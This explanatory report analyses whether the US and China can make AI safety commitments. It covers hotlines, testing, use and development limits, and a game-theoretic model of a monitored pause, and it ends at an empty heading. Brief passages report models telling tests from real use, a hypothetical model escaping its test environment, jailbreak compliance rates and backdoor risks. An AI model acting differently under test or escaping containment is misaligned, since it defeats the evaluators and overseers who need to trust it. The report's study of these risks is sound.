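# Whether rival countries can agree on AI safety commitments, and what scientific collaboration adds

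## What an AI safety commitment between rivals is, and what it needs to work

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a state or a developer about how it will build, test, use or report on advanced artificial intelligence. It can be a treaty, a sentence that two presidents agree on after a meeting, or a policy that a company puts on its website. Most existing commitments are not legally binding. They are hardest to make between countries that compete in the technology, above all the United States and China, which both want the lead for military and commercial reasons. Yet an accident or a crime that begins with one country's AI can cause harm in the other, and neither government can deal with that danger alone.

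Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first put AI on the agenda of a US-China summit in 2023, and Donald Trump and Xi discussed it again at all three of their meetings in 2026. Analysts disagree about the aim of such talks. Some want binding limits on what either country may build, some would settle for regular exchanges of technical advice, and others think the leading country should agree to nothing. Governments depend on scientists to measure how dangerous an AI system is and to devise ways of checking on a rival.

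### The basic terms

Any promise about advanced AI has to say which systems it covers. These systems are usually called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by over 100 experts, uses the term in roughly this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written by a mainly Chinese group, has a similar but wider definition that includes specialised models and robots. Other definitions are based on the danger to public safety or the amount of computation used in training. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists such definitions without settling on one.

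If a treaty sets its threshold by computation, inspectors can in principle measure it, whereas a threshold based on ability requires testing. But Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after initial training and from extra computation while a model is in use, so a threshold based only on initial training computation would miss part of what makes a model powerful.

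Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, or the number of operations they perform. An open-weight model has public weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output), so anyone can download and run it. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that gap persists, restricting only closed models would delay wider access to such abilities by a matter of months.

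Testing, or evaluation, means finding out what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. US AISI and UK AISI, which the American and British governments set up to study advanced models, describe the common methods in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Testers ask the model questions with known answers. They also give it software tools and a task to complete in a virtual environment, and a scientist may watch it work. In red-teaming, they try to trick it into answering requests that it should refuse. None of these methods yields certainty, and Bengio and colleagues warn that results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

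Verification is the separate job of gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. The evidence may come from a test, a record of chip use or an inspector's visit to a data centre. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI and found that most were fairly well supplied with institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

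### Who the parties are

Private companies build the leading models, so a government that makes a promise about frontier AI needs enough power over firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Alibaba and Zhipu, to keep that promise. The US government has shown that it has some power over American firms. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its newest models, and the company withdrew the publicly available one in response.

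Other countries have AI resources that the United States and China need or cannot control. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, on machines from the Netherlands. Data centres in third countries rent out computing power, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips that way, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Singapore gave its name to a list of safety research priorities that scientists from several countries drew up. Developers in France and the United Arab Emirates release their own models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that left out all these countries would have gaps, though how much the gaps matter depends on what the agreement covers.

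### Four kinds of commitment

The least demanding kind is a notification commitment, a promise to tell the other side about incidents, tests or plans. Neither side has to stop doing anything, though the one reporting suffers some embarrassment and perhaps reveals a weakness. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establish a line but state no duty to use it. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government had explained what counts as an incident or which agency would handle the messages.

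That first omission affects what gets reported. The World Internet Conference writers define an AI incident as an event that causes harm, such as injury or damage to infrastructure. For Bengio and colleagues, incident reporting also covers failures that could have caused harm but didn't. If a model gets out of its test environment in a laboratory and does no damage, the laboratory has something to report only under the second definition.

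A testing commitment is a promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, using agreed methods. Testing takes time in an industry where a delay of weeks matters, and it may require a company to give outsiders access to its most valuable product. At the summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four large developers agreed to give such access before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not yet given it to Britain's AI Safety Institute, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The firms had made this promise to a friendly government, and no rival state was involved.

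A use limit is a promise not to use AI for a stated purpose. In November 2024, for example, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was a mutual declaration and that neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it sensible anyway. A limit like this requires a party to give up almost nothing, so the ranking by how much each commitment demands is only rough. A limit that took away a weapon the generals wanted would demand far more. It would also be hard to check, since the same software can run with or without a person approving each decision.

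Even when rivals describe an agreement in friendly terms, it can be unclear what they have promised. After Trump and Xi met again in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control.

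The most demanding kind is a development limit: a promise not to build systems beyond a stated size or ability, or to pause building them. Some companies have made conditional promises of this kind. In May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 firms, including China's Zhipu, had promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. OpenAI and Meta have since published frameworks that set a level of danger at which they would halt development. The United States and China have made no such promise to each other. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Trump dismissed the general idea on the day the incident channel became public, telling reporters that his country is "not going to be putting on brakes".

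### Agreeing on aims and doing the work together

Rivals can commit to acting alike or to acting jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines coordination as acknowledging a shared view or agreeing on common goals, then pursuing them independently. Collaboration means pursuing the goals jointly, and cooperation covers both. The paper acknowledges that scholars also use these three words in other ways, but the distinction is useful.

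Its example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, and said they planned to share testing datasets and work on common guidelines. The statement itself did not start any joint projects. The United States signed it, but China did not.

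As an example of collaboration, Bucknall and colleagues cite the testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes before Anthropic released the model in October 2024. The institutes ran separate tests of its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and compared their findings. In the American test, the model solved 32.5 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best older model in the comparison. The British test used 47 challenges, some of them private, and the model solved 36 per cent of the easier ones, against 29 per cent for its best competitor. Both institutes acknowledge that differences this small may be noise. Still, two allies testing the same model got opposite rankings, so rivals who wanted to rely on each other's results would first have to agree on a method.

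Rivals can coordinate with or without a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander want the American-Chinese dialogue to stay "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each side would share what it has learned about testing and safeguards, but neither would adopt a measure in return for a concession. McGuire's limits would need a bargain, which requires more verification. A country that holds back only in exchange for the other's restraint has to know whether the other is complying, whereas one that would have restrained itself anyway gives up nothing extra if the other cheats.

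Diplomats also distinguish two channels for talks. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as the American-Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts from the same countries, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants issue joint statements on the risks. The World Internet Conference report comes out of similar contacts. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and its contributors include people from Huawei, Tencent and European safety groups.

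Experts in Track II talks can explore ideas that no official could endorse, because their talks bind nobody. That freedom has limits. The World Internet Conference study left out military AI, although that is the one area in which American and Chinese leaders have spoken of limiting how AI is used.

### Four conditions for a commitment that holds

First, each party must be better off joining than staying out. Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals have cooperated on strategic technology when neither could manage a risk alone. The incident channel fits that pattern, since it takes little effort and might prevent a misunderstanding. A development limit is much harder to justify, because the leading country must believe that the danger it avoids outweighs the lead it risks. Trump does not believe this. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September.

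The parties also have to agree on the relevant facts, including the size of that lead. Trump put it at a year or more. The British estimate of four to seven months measures the gap between open and closed models in one skill, but because nearly all Chinese models are open, it gives some reason to doubt his figure. A government that believes the gap is eighteen months would judge the risk of a pause very differently from one that believes it is six. These facts matter little for a hotline, which requires only a shared definition of an incident. A development limit depends on a judgement about systems that do not yet exist, and Bengio and colleagues report that their own contributors disagree about how fast abilities will grow and how severe the risks may become.

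The third condition is that the parties can check compliance. The record of company promises is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they describe outside assessment of the newer safety frameworks as limited so far. Between rivals, the harm from being unable to check depends on the kind of promise. A government that receives no incident reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or they were concealed, but it has lost little by joining. Under a development limit, the same ignorance could be ruinous, because one party could secretly advance while the others keep to the agreement, which is known as a breakout.

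Finally, checking compliance must not reveal secrets that matter more to a party than the agreement does. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons draw on secret knowledge, and that a hostile partner could plant a backdoor, or hidden way in, in software that the two sides build together. This condition conflicts with the third, since an inspector who sees more can be surer of compliance but also learns more that is useful to a competitor. The problem hardly arises for a hotline, which involves no inspection, but it is serious for a ceiling on development. To rule out a breakout, the parties would have to look closely at each other's data centres or models, which are the assets each most wants to keep from the other.

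## When two rivals gain from restraint, and when racing pays better

Two governments may both prefer slower AI development and still refuse to slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side is better off if both hold back than if neither does, but each is also better off going ahead, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end up in a race that neither wanted.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what it would take to escape this dilemma through a pause in frontier AI development. A leading country and a follower each choose whether to pause or to advance. In the main example, the payoff to each country depends on the two choices as follows:

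| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both make the same choice, each expects half the control, so it has 3 units at stake. The assumed chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it takes all the control and gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while the country that pauses gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

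Each country gains 1.5 more from restraint than from a race, but a successful breakout would bring it another 0.7. The countries can use part of the 1.5 for monitoring, to remove the temptation to break out.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Suppose one country secretly advances. The response window is the time the other has to discover this breakout and act before it loses its position. If it finds out within that window, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable in this example because racing gives the other country a higher payoff (1.0) than waiting while its rival advances (0.6).

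Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month that it would produce against a cheat, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if its average result is no better than compliance:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The least monitoring that deters a breakout is therefore 0.383/*w*. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

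Each unit of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from restraint. So *m* also has an upper bound of 1.5/27, or 0.0556, which is about one finding every 18 months. Both bounds can hold only if 0.383/*w* is no greater than 0.0556, which requires a window of at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the *m* needed to deter a breakout lowers each country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint.

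### Why time runs out during a pause

If the follower cheats while the leader pauses, the leader's window to respond is the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to draw level. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of technical knowledge from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. Catching up takes longer than the initial six-month lead because diffusion, which supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the outset in the full model, slows as there is less left to copy. The follower then has to rely more on its own slower research.

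During the pause, both countries freeze the abilities of their AI systems, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Research capacity doubles only every twelve months, because additional compute brings diminishing returns. Even so, a secret programme that begins in the second year starts from the same level of ability as one that begins on the first day, with far more computing power.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
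|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement. By month 24, restraint is worth 0.699 to each of them, less than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The gap in ability is still exactly what it was on the first day, so a government that watched only that gap would miss the change.

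Some people want a longer pause than this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has set out a plan for a verified five-year pause. Its *How to pace the US frontier* separately proposes limits on American companies that could grow into international limits.

### What would make an agreement last longer

The price of monitoring and the growth of compute most affect how long an agreement can last. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement in Gan's example lasts through month 31.8, close to the point where too little time remains before its planned end for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9, which suggests that a pause would last longer if it also covered new data centres.

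Slow reactions also shorten the agreement. If a government needs one month to restart after a discovery, the agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. A cabinet that spends eight weeks arguing over ambiguous evidence would therefore shorten the agreement's workable life by eight months.

The parties could also promise to match each other's safety research for as long as the pause holds. In the simulation, a 36-month pause with this extra term carries about a third less risk of catastrophe than one without it. Applying the same reduction to the example's 10 per cent risk raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This small rise gives each country more to lose by cheating and makes it willing to spend more on monitoring. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

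Agreement is harder when the countries are more evenly matched. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so no agreement is possible at the original price, though one could begin at half that price. If the countries are also equal in ability, a country that breaks out of the agreement takes the lead at once, and the result depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In the example, no agreement is possible if six months is enough, but one can last until month 12.4 if it takes twelve.

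### How far to trust the numbers

The date of 18.9 months is an illustration. Gan states that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, and it gives the follower a fixed twelve months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks as well, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

Other assumptions about risk give different results. The AI Futures Project's worked example, the source of many of the inputs, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75 per cent if development goes ahead at full speed. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would keep waiting rather than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart is not credible until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and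 10.4. At 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but restraint is worth so much less that the agreement ends almost as soon as it begins.

Even with monitoring, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. An agreement adds a second stable outcome, in which both countries hold back, but to reach it each government has to expect the other to comply.

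Deterrence in this model also provides limited protection. At the start of the pause, monitoring has a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout within the window. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a breakout attempted anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and a defence ministry is unlikely to consider that secure. By the same formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

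The example assumes that a country loses its position once it is overtaken at the frozen level, but a successful breakout may bring only a temporary lead. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for the full 36 months. The follower pulls ahead, but then it has nobody left to copy from, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Once the leader restarts, it still gets first to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If all that matters is who gets there first, the follower has no reason to cheat. The 18.9 months matter only if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

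The size of the benefit from pausing is uncertain for a related reason. It depends on whether the first country to reach the most advanced stage can end the danger from the other's programme. Assuming it can, a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the risk of global catastrophe in the simulation from 80 per cent to 7. Without that assumption, a race carries a risk of 99 per cent, and the same pause lowers it only to 79. Even if the assumption holds, the leader could get most of the first year's benefit alone, since a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk to 29 per cent, compared with 27 for a mutual one. An agreement matters most in the second and third years, when a leader that paused alone would lose its lead.

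### How far behind China is

The model's six-month lag comes from the AI Futures Project, which suggested a range of four to eight months. Current estimates of how far China is behind the frontier mostly fall in or near that range, well below the year or more that Trump claims. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, put the American lead at several months or more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. The larger figure is probably more accurate, because developers can prepare for public tests. But the analysis compares open models with closed ones, so it measures China's position only indirectly.

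The Chinese company Moonshot narrowed the gap with leading US models during 2026. In July, its model Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The software developer Willison (2026) reported that its successor that autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Such a ranking can change with the next release, and it leaves out models that companies use only internally, which a pause would have to cover.

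Six months is therefore a fair guess for the lag, though it may slightly overstate the American lead. In Gan's model, how the follower has kept up matters more than the lag. A country that stays six months behind through its own research alone catches a paused leader in six months, which is shorter than the critical window, while one that depends on copying takes twelve. Anthropic's account supports the second case. It attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, but also to evasion of export controls and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Anthropic's account is right, a pause in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal, as the AI Futures Project also argues. But if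 Chinese researchers could have made most of this progress without American models, they would catch up in less than twelve months.

### When inspection is itself a danger

All these calculations assume that monitoring takes only money and effort. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that its main drawback is what inspectors learn about the country they inspect.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power for less, but they seldom do. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the obstacle is the military information that inspections reveal. Someone who searches a base for forbidden weapons also learns about the permitted ones and how to attack them. An agreement has to be transparent enough for one side to detect cheating and secure enough that the other does not give away a military advantage, and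 sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspections did no harm, the model implies that some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The superpowers reached a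 treaty in 1987 after devising narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Iraq is the most striking case because it obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes. Inspectors most needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between proving compliance and protecting Saddam's security. That is hard to establish, but recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials worried about what inspections would expose.

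Frontier AI resembles the aircraft more than the battleships. A data centre is large and easy to find, but from outside it is hard to tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a stronger model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that states do not want to limit the military uses of such technologies if that means losing the civilian ones. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out what inspectors might learn. In the example, if each government minded the exposure of its secrets as much as the direct cost of monitoring, the total burden would double and there would be no agreement. A third party could in theory inspect both countries and report only whether they comply, but both would have to trust it.

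### What rivals know about each other's strength

Governments learn about each other without any agreement, from benchmarks, publications and spies. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that better information can intensify a race. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and a disaster that harms both states is more likely if the winner has invested less in safety.

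If the states discover that they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. If they discover that they are close, each cuts corners on safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliably a small advantage in performance brings victory. Knowing each other's position makes a race safer than secrecy does when luck plays a large part, but more dangerous when the slightly stronger side almost always wins and the two are bitter enemies.

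Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both cases with historical examples, but they chose the examples to fit the model, not to test it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its 40. Better information would have slowed that race. In the satellite race, information had the opposite effect. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower saw how close the two countries were and gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent.

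The United States and China are close in AI, and many people in both countries think a small lead could be decisive. Each new benchmark result that shows the two nearly level may therefore push developers to take less care. A notification commitment that revealed abilities but required no restraint might have the same effect.

### The case for keeping a lead

The best argument against a pause is that if a close race makes countries careless, one remedy is for one side to pull well ahead. Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening export controls on chips and preventing distillation. When a rival is just behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A long lead would ease both problems. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal model of risky technology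 races, gives this argument some support because a laggard in the model that is not very capable does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up.

The argument is also about who would hold power. Anthropic expects that a government could put a new hacking or targeting ability into military use within weeks, and it does not want the Chinese Communist Party, which already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, to get one first. It is also unimpressed by the safety record of Chinese developers. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when the United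 States is well ahead.

The company stands to profit if its Chinese competitors remain short of chips. That does not make its argument wrong, but a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. An American laboratory that is two years ahead of China may be only two weeks ahead of another American laboratory, which would leave it little time for that work.

A country can keep its lead while preparing to negotiate. The American think tank IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare means of verification. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the same proposals, adds that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

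Whether a lead helps an agreement depends on the kind of lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, which leaves more time to respond to a breakout. But if the leader could also expect 60 per cent of the control instead of 50, the follower would gain less from restraint and more from cheating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9. Stafford and Trager (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *The IAEA Solution* about a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. When the rewards of being first are high, that bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

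### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) replies to people who want speed above all in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. They expect AGI to give its owner the power to dominate every other country, and they see a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. The paper responds by changing them one at a time.

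They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing raises the risk of several catastrophes, and a technical method for making AI obey its owners would deal with only one of them. It would not stop a country that feared defeat from starting a preventive war, for instance. Racing also undermines safety research. Much of that research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous, and these tests are little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. If development is twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

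They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring domination and a large one is hard to keep when a rival can steal a model's weights or sabotage a data centre. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since rivals that cooperate could develop safety methods together and enforce common rules. If one country shows restraint, the other now does best by doing the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

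The last change affects the result most and has the least support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely such cooperation is, and admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it. They are also unsure about deterring a race by threatening to sabotage the other side's AI projects instead, because that could escalate to war. In their final table, a country whose rival races still does better by racing, scoring 1 rather than 0. Gan's model has the same structure once there is enough monitoring. In both, a government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

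For this reason their most important claim may be that a country that announces a race leads its rival to race too, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI under way, and cited modest government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the free release of many leading models. Some of that evidence is becoming outdated. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories were beginning to keep their best models to themselves, although Moonshot has since promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

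Anthropic's position differs somewhat from the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against. It rejects the idea of a finish line and wants the lead partly so that developers have time to be careful. But they define racing by two priorities, refusing to slow down and trying to slow competitors, and the export controls Anthropic supports serve the second. China would feel the effect of the controls immediately, but would have only the US government's word that the time gained was for safety.

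## How closely the American and Chinese AI research communities are tied

From 2008 until at least 2021, American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. But several recent studies conclude that the two communities are separating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited the movement of researchers between countries as one sign that no race was under way, so a real separation would weaken their case. It would also leave both governments with fewer experts who know how the other side works when they try to agree on a test or the definition of an incident.

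### How many papers they write together

A raw count of joint papers mostly reflects how much each country publishes. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, therefore compared the real pattern of collaboration with what chance would produce. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and built a network of countries for each year, in which the strength of a link is the number of papers two countries wrote together. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. Those papers made up about 5 per cent of Italy's joint papers but almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's, so France matters more to Tunisia than the raw numbers suggest.

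They then generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks every country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers, but chance decides who works with whom. The average number of papers between two countries across the 500 networks is the expected number. A z-score measures how far reality departs from it:

z = (observed papers − expected papers) / standard deviation across the random networks

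Gallo and colleagues treat a score above 2 as a significant tie. Averaged over 2017 to 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries, while China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China did not have a significant tie with each other.

The number of American-Chinese papers rose over the whole period, but the number expected by chance rose faster. As a hypothetical example, suppose two countries write 90 joint papers when 100 would be expected by chance, and some years later write 600 when 1,000 would be expected. Their joint output has grown more than sixfold, but the shortfall has grown from 10% to 40%. Gallo and colleagues found the same widening gap in citations.

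Politics cannot explain the whole gap, which has been widening since the early 2000s, long before Washington began to discourage joint research. By the same measure, Europe's most productive countries have also drifted apart, although no comparable rivalry divides them. Large research countries tend to act as hubs for smaller partners, a pattern that a random network does not account for.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) date the separation much later. Using 1.4 million papers from a different database, they divide the years 2000 to 2025 into four phases. Western countries led the network until 2009, and China became a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 despite growing political strain, and from 2022 the network split into two camps. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the study puts the peak of American-Chinese collaboration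 in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has since fallen.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gallo and colleagues measure collaboration against what the size of the two communities predicts, and the AI papers they study end just before Zhang's fourth phase begins. Collaboration can also fall as a share of research while the number of joint papers rises. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, found that joint AI papers had increased by 3 per cent, more slowly than before, at a time when other data suggested that American-Chinese research was declining overall.

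More recent figures come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading meetings in machine learning. WIRED found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 had authors from both the United States and China, compared with 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, explains how the share of China's scientific papers with foreign co-authors can fall without anyone withdrawing from collaboration. China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Papers written entirely by authors in China rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million, while those with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to about 230,000. Internationally co-authored papers therefore grew by more than 60 per cent, but their share of the total fell from 23 to 18 per cent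 because domestic papers grew faster.

Wagner found that the international share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, physics and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security restrictions had caused the fall, the largest drops should have been in fields with military uses. But Wagner does not claim to measure the effect of policy, and the figures cover China's partners in every country, so they would not show a shift from American to European co-authors. Such a shift may be under way. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* describes an analysis of all the sciences that attributes the decline in China's foreign collaboration to fewer partnerships with the United States.

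For an agreement, the number of joint papers probably matters more than their share. A government needs perhaps a few dozen experts who know their counterparts well, and it gains little if those experts make up a larger part of the field. But the relevant experts are those who work on safety, and there seems to be no published count of American-Chinese papers on AI safety alone. Joint papers could make up a smaller share of safety research than of AI research as a whole. 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, a Taiwanese news report, describes Chinese researchers as concentrating on technical results and engineering while their colleagues in Silicon Valley often get caught up in debates about AI safety, but it gives no figures to support this impression.

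### Where Chinese-trained researchers work

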